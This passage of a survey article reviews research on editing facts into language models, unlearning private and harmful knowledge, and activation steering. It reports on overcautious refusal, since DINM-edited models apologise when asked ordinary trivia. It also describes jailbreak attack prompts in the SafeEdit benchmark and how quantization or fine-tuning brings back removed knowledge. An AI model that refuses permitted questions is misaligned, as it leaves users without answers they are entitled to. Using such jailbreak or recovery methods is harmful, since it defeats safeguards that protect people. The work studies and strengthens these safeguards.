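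WISE copies the second matrix, W, of one feed-forward layer in the later part of the network and makes every edit in the copy, W', leaving W unchanged. For each question, a router selects which matrix to use. It computes the length of the vector a(W' − W), where a is the activity that reaches the matrix, to measure how differently the two matrices would respond. Training raises this value for edited questions and lowers it for unrelated ones. The threshold is the smallest value among the edited questions. A new question goes to the copy if its value is above the threshold and to the original matrix otherwise.

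The copy could still fill up with conflicting edits, so WISE splits the edits into groups. Each group gets its own version of the copy and can change only a random selection of its weights. In the best setting with two groups, each could change 20% of the weights, so about 4% were open to both. To merge the versions, WISE discards the smallest changes, determines whether each weight should go up or down overall, and averages the changes in that direction. Some overlap helped, perhaps because versions that change some of the same weights are easier to merge.

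The result adds 0.64% to the model's parameters and makes it about 3% slower. A variant keeps several copies instead of merging them and uses the router to select the best match. After 3,000 edits, its average over the three measures was 73%, but with a perfect choice of copy it would have been 82%, so much of the remaining error came from the router. Training the router also lowered reliability after 1,000 edits from 84% to 77%, but without that training locality was only 72%.

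These results may overstate how well WISE works. The locality questions came from a different dataset, which makes them easier to tell apart from the edits. WISE also did badly in Yang and colleagues' tests, where models had to write their own answers.

Some of the comparisons also conflict with *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, where 100 edits with GRACE reduced the same model's MMLU score to zero, even though GRACE doesn't change the original weights. Here, GRACE preserved every unrelated answer. MEND, by contrast, did worse here than in that paper. The two studies probably set up these methods differently, and small implementation details seem to matter a lot in this field.

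### Half a million edits

More recent methods keep working through far more edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied why UltraEdit and a few similar methods can handle tens of thousands. These methods share a step called lifelong normalization. For each edit, they compute a gradient that indicates how the output of the edited layer should change. They subtract the average of all the gradients so far and divide by their spread. They then solve for a small weight change that produces the desired shift.

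Suppose the gradients for four edits are (6,0), (4,0), (5,1) and (5,−1). They all point in nearly the same direction, so each edit would disturb the others. Their average is (5,0), and subtracting it leaves (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). The first and third are now at right angles, so their weight changes interfere much less. The estimate of the average improves as edits accumulate, which helps explain the surprising finding that edits worked better when others had come before them.

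StableEdit, the researchers' own version, makes a few practice edits first to get a good estimate and normalizes more thoroughly. After 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE, it answered 91% of the edited questions and 88% of the reworded ones correctly. UltraEdit scored slightly lower, and MEMIT scored almost zero. After 500,000 edits from another dataset, WikiBigEdit, StableEdit scored 72% on the edited questions and 67% on the reworded ones. Results on five general language tasks stayed about level through 30,000 edits, so the 2024 limit of a few dozen edits no longer holds for the best methods.

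It's harder to say how many unrelated answers changed. StableEdit scored 48% on ZsRE's unrelated questions, while the unedited model scored 39%. An unedited model would score 100% on locality as defined earlier, so this test seems to count correct answers rather than unchanged ones.

Reasoning improved much less than recall. After StableEdit made 20,000 edits from WikiBigEdit to Mistral-7B, the model correctly answered 79% of the edited questions but only 37% of those that needed several steps. With normalization switched off, the edits had practically no effect, and the scores were 39% and 30%.

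### Why edits do not spread

Part of the explanation may be that locate-then-edit methods don't locate facts. ZJUNLP examined this in its KnowEdit work using causal tracing, the technique ROME relies on. For the Japanese band SMAP, the researchers traced the fact that the band comes from Japan, a related question about its language, and an unrelated fact about the type of group it is. If tracing found the fact itself, the first two results should be more like each other than like the third. Instead, all three pointed to roughly the same layers. A larger test also found little difference between related and unrelated facts. Tracing seems to find where the model processes SMAP, not where it stores a particular fact about the band.

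The group's survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes how a model uses knowledge (recalling it, applying it or creating something new) from how that knowledge changes over time. It also discusses why knowledge stored in weights is fragile.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the whole route by which a model produces a fact. They treated the model as a network whose nodes are its attention heads and feed-forward layers, along with the input and the output. Each node receives the sum of what earlier nodes produced, so the researchers could cut one connection by replacing its contribution with zero. They gave the model a prompt such as "The official language of France is", cut each connection in turn and computed

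S = log p(French) before the cut − log p(French) after it.

If cutting a connection lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.39, S is about 0.03, and the connection probably isn't needed. If the probability falls to 0.10, S is about 1.39. The connections whose S meets a chosen threshold form the knowledge circuit.

In GPT-2 medium, circuits with less than 10% of the model's connections kept most of its accuracy. For the facts used to find them, the right answer was among the circuit's top ten predictions 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. On other facts of the same kinds, the circuits averaged 47% and the full model 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero. Results varied widely by kind of fact. The circuit for countries' languages scored 75% compared with the full model's 16%, but the one for the color of a fruit's inside scored 13% compared with 93%.

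In the example about France, one attention head responds to the word "language" and another carries information from "France" to the end of the sentence. A feed-forward layer combines them, and "French" becomes the top prediction. ROME changes only a feed-forward layer, so it depends on these other components to produce the new answer.

The researchers then compared circuits before and after edits, including one meant to make the model answer "Intel". After an edit with ROME, an attention head that had copied the word "controller" from the prompt carried "Intel" forward instead. FT-M wrote "Intel" so strongly into the layer it edited that the word dominated the later layers. Both edited models also wrongly named Intel as the creator of Windows Server. This suggests the edits added a strong signal to the circuit without necessarily changing what the model had stored.

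The same thing happens with questions that need a further step. After an edit changed the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, the model answered "China" when asked for that country's currency and capital. An attention head that used to pick out the final answer now picked out "China". The unedited model had answered such questions correctly, but it often gave the same answer when the researchers deleted the part of the question that called for the first step. It may therefore have been using a shortcut that an edit to one fact wouldn't update.

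Ou and colleagues (2025) tracked how circuits form as a model learns new facts in continued training. They found that the model learns facts more easily when they relate to something it has already learned. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) uses circuits to study one kind of hallucination.

### Getting the model to use the new fact

CaKE, which the group presented at EMNLP 2025, applies the lesson to editing. It trains the model on examples that require reasoning with the new fact, so that the fact becomes available at the steps where the model needs it. This improved results by about 20% on MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions about edited facts.

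Newer models may need less help to reason with corrections. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, applied older editing methods to recent models and asked complex questions in an ordinary chat. The models used the edited fact fluently in a high proportion of cases. Earlier tests had usually given the model an unfinished sentence, such as one about the job of a certain person's father, to complete at once. A chat model can presumably start from the edited fact and work through the steps in its reply.

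The researchers also give a theoretical reason for the earlier failures. An edit specifies what the model should write after one question. Many different models could satisfy it and still disagree about every question that depends on it, so the edit alone doesn't determine whether the model reasons correctly. Strong reasoning ability makes correct answers to those questions more likely, but not certain for every edit. When the researchers asked about a different property of an edited subject, models edited with MEMIT still preferred the edited answer to the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. Tests by He and colleagues in 2025 also call for caution, because their models also wrote their own answers and mostly failed to combine edited facts with others.

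Facts learned in ordinary training can be unstable too. ZJUNLP reported at the 2026 ACL conference that a model that gives the same right answer every time may still abandon it when the surrounding text interferes only mildly.

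## Can editing or unlearning remove harmful and private knowledge?

Removing information from a model is harder to test than correcting a fact. Researchers can test a correction by checking that the model gives the right answer, but after a removal, the model has to withhold the information however someone asks for it, and some people will try hard to get it.

### Making a model refuse

Chat models usually refuse a plainly harmful question. They are more likely to answer it when it is placed inside an attack prompt, which is text designed to get around the refusal, often by setting up a role-play. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SafeEdit, a benchmark of such requests. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, including illegal activities, bias and privacy, and the researchers combined these 540 questions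 with 48 attack prompts. Each request comes with a safe answer and an unsafe one.

ROME and MEMIT can't make this kind of edit because they attach a fact to a named subject, and a harmful request may not have one. The researchers' own method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), looks for the layer where safe and unsafe answers differ most. It runs both answers to one request through the model and picks

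ℓ* = the layer ℓ with the largest ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖,

where h_ℓ is the model's internal state after layer ℓ. DINM then trains only the second feed-forward matrix of that layer, for ten steps, to reduce

L = −0.1 log P′(safe answer | X, S) + KL(P′(· | q, S) ‖ P(· | q, S)).

X is the harmful request, q is an ordinary one, and P and P′ are the model's probabilities before and after the change. S is a short instruction that DINM appends to every request, telling the model to answer if the request is reasonable. The first term falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the model's response to the ordinary request departs further from the original.

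The researchers edited each model with one request and tested it on four variants: the question alone, the question with a different attack prompt, a different question with the same attack prompt, and a different question with a different attack prompt. The table shows the average share of safe replies to these variants and the score on TriviaQA's quiz questions, in percent.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, safe replies | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, quiz | Mistral-7B, safe replies | Mistral-7B, quiz |
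|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.5 | 55.2 | 47.3 | 51.2 |
| FT-L | 74.0 | 55.7 | 57.4 | 56.3 |
| MEND | 62.5 | 55.3 | 66.1 | 54.8 |
| DINM | 86.7 | 53.4 | 96.8 | 47.5 |

An edit based on one category also protected against the others, so DINM does more than memorize a refusal. But some of the drop in quiz scores comes from refusing too much. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, an edited model typically output an apology and a statement that it had no opinions. DINM's refusals also tend to repeat the same sentence over and over.

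The researchers compared DINM with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard safety method that trains on many pairs of better and worse answers. On Mistral, DINM averaged 97% safe replies and DPO 94%, but DPO cut the quiz score further, to 6% compared with 43% for DINM. On LLaMA2, DPO scored 84%, while DINM's result depended on the example used for the edit. Three examples gave 84%, 88% and 93%, an average of 88%, although the paper's main comparison gives 92% for DINM.

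### Does DINM erase anything?

Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO and ordinary fine-tuning leave the harmful parts of the network in place and route activity around them, while DINM partly erases them. Their ablations remove one part of the method at a time to measure how much it contributes. The table gives the average percentage of safe replies, this time including replies to the request used for the edit.

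| Version | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 44 | 46 |
| Appended instruction only | 65 | 72 |
| Weight change only | 82 | 80 |
| Both, at a randomly chosen layer | 80 | 68 |
| Both, at the layer DINM picks | 89 | 97 |

The instruction alone, which erases nothing, provides about half of the total gain. The choice of layer also matters, especially on Mistral, where the randomly chosen layer was the first. Layers 15 and 31 did better, at 77% and 78%, but still fell well short of the last layer, 32, which DINM picked for every test request. DINM's formula for choosing a layer may favor late layers regardless of content, because internal states tend to grow larger with depth and the formula doesn't correct for their size.

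The direct evidence for erasure is weak. The researchers measured the toxicity of the edited weights with a probe they trained on toxic comments. DINM reduced this toxicity by 2.72%, a small change compared with the gain of 50 percentage points in safe replies. DPO and fine-tuning barely changed the toxicity. The researchers also found that DINM left the activity flowing into the edited matrix unchanged, but this is necessarily true because DINM changes nothing before that matrix. They call the mechanism hypothetical.

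The safety scores also rely on a classifier that the group trained on 1,800 hand-labeled replies. It agreed with the human labels about 97% of the time, compared with 86% for the existing classifier it started from.

### What should go and what should stay

Private information is also hard to remove because a model usually holds other facts about the same person that it should keep. Zhang and colleagues found that, on KnowEdit's dataset for erasing private information, ROME blocked 85% of the target answers but left only about half of the unrelated ones unchanged.

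Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, tried to use American and European law to separate what a model should forget from what it should keep. For example, a model should forget where J.K. Rowling lives but still be able to name her best-known work. Their benchmark, KnowUnDo, has 1,059 questions about 60 invented authors. The model should forget their parents, email addresses and home addresses but remember their names, genres and awards. Another 1,590 questions concern 30 copyrighted books. The model should lose the ability to rewrite or extend the text but still be able to review or recommend the book, since US law generally treats reviews and recommendations as fair use.

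The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, so each step makes the unwanted answer less likely. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, it removed 97% of the private answers but kept only 2.5% of the answers the model should have retained. Continuing to train the model on the answers it should retain gave a better balance, with 90% removed and 66% kept.

The researchers' method, MemFlex, first chooses which parts of the model to train. For each part i, it computes one gradient for the information to forget, Gᵢ(forget), and one for the information to keep, Gᵢ(keep). It trains only the parts where

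cos(Gᵢ(forget), Gᵢ(keep)) < μ and ‖Gᵢ(forget)‖ > σ.

The first condition leaves out parts where the two gradients point in similar directions, because forgetting there would also disturb knowledge that should stay. The second leaves out parts that matter little for forgetting. The thresholds μ and σ are set in advance. MemFlex removed 83% of the private answers and kept 82% of the other answers. For copyrighted books, the figures were 100% and 80%. This is a much better balance, but a company that must delete someone's address could hardly accept a 17% failure rate.

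### Training on new answers

Gradient ascent trains a model to avoid certain text without training it on what to write instead. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, compare the result to a seesaw, because lowering the probability of one word raises the probability of others, which may be nonsense or a different piece of private information. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler version of gradient ascent, has the same problem. When asked for an address, the paper's unlearned models wrote "at at at".

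ReLearn trains the model on harmless replacement answers. Another language model rewrites each question in four ways, for example by adding context or noise, and writes a deliberately vague answer. When asked how fans can contact an invented author, the model learns to mention "conventional electronic communication channels" instead of giving an email address. A further check rejects answers that contain new private details. Training also includes general questions and examples of answers the model should keep. On those examples, a penalty discourages the model from drifting from the original.

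Older measures can miss leaks and gibberish, so the researchers introduced three new ones. The forgetting rate is the share of answers that contain few of the key names and details, or that a separate model judges to contradict the original. The retention rate is the share of answers that contain enough of those details and don't contradict the original. A linguistic score combines the text's predictability with the richness of its vocabulary, an idea taken from research on the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease.

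The table shows results for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, in percent. TOFU is another benchmark about invented authors. Gradient ascent and NPO also trained the model on the answers it should keep.

| Method | KnowUnDo privacy, forgotten | KnowUnDo privacy, kept | TOFU, forgotten | TOFU, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100 | 6 | 100 | 22 |
| NPO | 99 | 45 | 100 | 54 |
| ReLearn | 88 | 74 | 81 | 98 |

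Three volunteers rated answers from 1 to 5. ReLearn scored 4.3 for forgetting and 4.9 for fluency, while NPO scored 4.8 and 1.2. Just storing the weights in a different number format lowered NPO's forgetting rate by 18%, so some of the information was evidently still in the model. A common attack prompt lowered it by 9%. Neither weakened ReLearn, although ReLearn forgot less to begin with.

### A high score from a broken model

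The group's entry in a 2025 competition at the SemEval workshop shows how misleading unlearning scores can be. The task was to make a model with seven billion weights forget stories, real documents and invented biographies containing details such as phone numbers. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to train one version that forgot too much and another that forgot too little. They then merged the two with the same steps WISE uses to combine its groups of edits.

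The merged model came second among 26 teams' entries. It scored 0.944 out of 1 on forgetting and retention, but only 0.048 on a test based on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's predictions whether it was trained on a given text. Ideally, the attacker does no better than chance. A very low score can mean that the model still assigns the text a high probability, or that it assigns a suspiciously low one, which reveals that someone tried to remove the text. In the team's own tests, the merged model had scored an almost perfect 0.997. The team suggests that the organizers' hidden data may have differed from its own.

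Even the model with the near-perfect score was badly damaged. It answered a request for an email address with a long row of sixes, and did the same when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. On 50 common-knowledge questions phrased like those it had been trained to forget, its score fell from 88% to 35%, but its score on the general exam MMLU barely changed. The team warned that neither membership inference nor overlap with the original text is enough to show that unlearning succeeded.

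### Steering the model while it runs

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EasyEdit2*, describe the group's steering toolkit. Its basic method runs pairs of contrasting answers, such as safe and unsafe ones, through the model and records the internal state h at one layer. The average difference gives a vector v. While the model writes, the toolkit replaces h with

h + λv,

where λ sets the strength. A user can turn the vector off, reverse it or merge it with others. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the share of non-toxic continuations from 58% to 65% and the share of positive ones from 59% to 73%.

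A vector made this way also picks up whatever else differs between the answers. To reduce this, Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Beyond Prompt Engineering*, 2025) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their method, Steering Target Atoms, builds the vector from the features that are stronger and more often active in safe answers. On SafeEdit, it raised the share of safe replies from the chat version of Gemma-2-9B from 70% to 96%, but the model's score on school math problems fell from 76% to 72%. The simpler vector reached 91% safe replies with almost no loss in math.

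Both vectors beat safety instructions in the prompt, which reached at most 79%. Even a vector made from an instruction worked better than the instruction itself. But in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that prompting was better overall at controlling personality, sentiment and style. The results may differ because SafeEdit's attacks are built to override written instructions, while no one was trying to override them in the later study.

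That study also tested how precise steering can be. A broad goal might be to sound enthusiastic, a narrower one to sound celebratory, and the narrowest to use the word "hooray". On a scale from 0 to 4, the simple vector's score fell from about 3 for broad goals to below 0.1 for the narrowest ones. The score of a vector trained for the purpose fell from about 3 to below 2, while prompting stayed near 3. So steering seems poorly suited to changing a single fact or withholding one phone number. Better-labeled features help, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that steering with sparse autoencoders still doesn't quite match prompting on another benchmark, AxBench.

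Stronger steering also makes a model less useful. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured this with pairs of answers that differ only in the trait they want to control. If p is the probability of the answer with the trait and n that of the answer without it, then

preference = log(p / n), and utility = log((p + n) / (1 − p − n)).

If p is 0.3 and n is 0.1, preference is 1.1 and utility is −0.4. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, preference doubles to 2.2. Utility falls to −2.2 because the model now assigns 90% of its probability to other text, much of which may not answer the question.

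As steering got stronger, preference rose steadily at first and then leveled off, while utility was highest with almost no steering. The researchers think that strong steering pushes activations outside the range the later layers learned to handle in training. Fine-tuning a few weights produced similar curves, so the trade-off isn't specific to steering. Their training method, SPLIT, reduces the loss of utility.

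### The case against relying on these methods

Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad object to editing more generally in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (2023). They argue that editing can't systematically fix language models' errors and that it encourages people to trust models as sources of fact. They would rather keep facts in an external store or tie a model's statements to identified sources, and they advise against uses that depend critically on editing.

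This is a strong objection to correcting facts one at a time, but it applies less well to DINM, where one edit changed the model's response to many kinds of request. An external store can't replace removal, because a model given new documents can still reveal what it already contains.

A more serious problem for safety is that removed knowledge may come back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-2 was made to forget answers from TOFU and then fine-tuned on them. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, or IDK (which, like ReLearn, trains on replacement answers) quickly recovered the answers. The paper's method, DareU, slowed the recovery but didn't match a model retrained without the data. An attacker who already had the answers wouldn't need to recover them, but the speed of recovery suggests that much of the knowledge had remained in the weights.

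Newer methods do better when tested with ordinary questions. *KUDA* (2026) reports complete removal on the TOFU benchmark with almost no loss of other abilities, and its unlearned model answers questions about the removed data as if it had never seen that data. But questioning the model is a weaker test than trying to train the knowledge back in.

The same tools can also insert falsehoods or make a safe model harmful.

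The SemEval paper argues that researchers shouldn't overload unlearning with goals such as resistance to relearning, and should focus on removing information on request and on better tests. That seems reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private and needs to stop its chatbot from giving out someone's address. It is harder to accept for dangerous knowledge in open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them.
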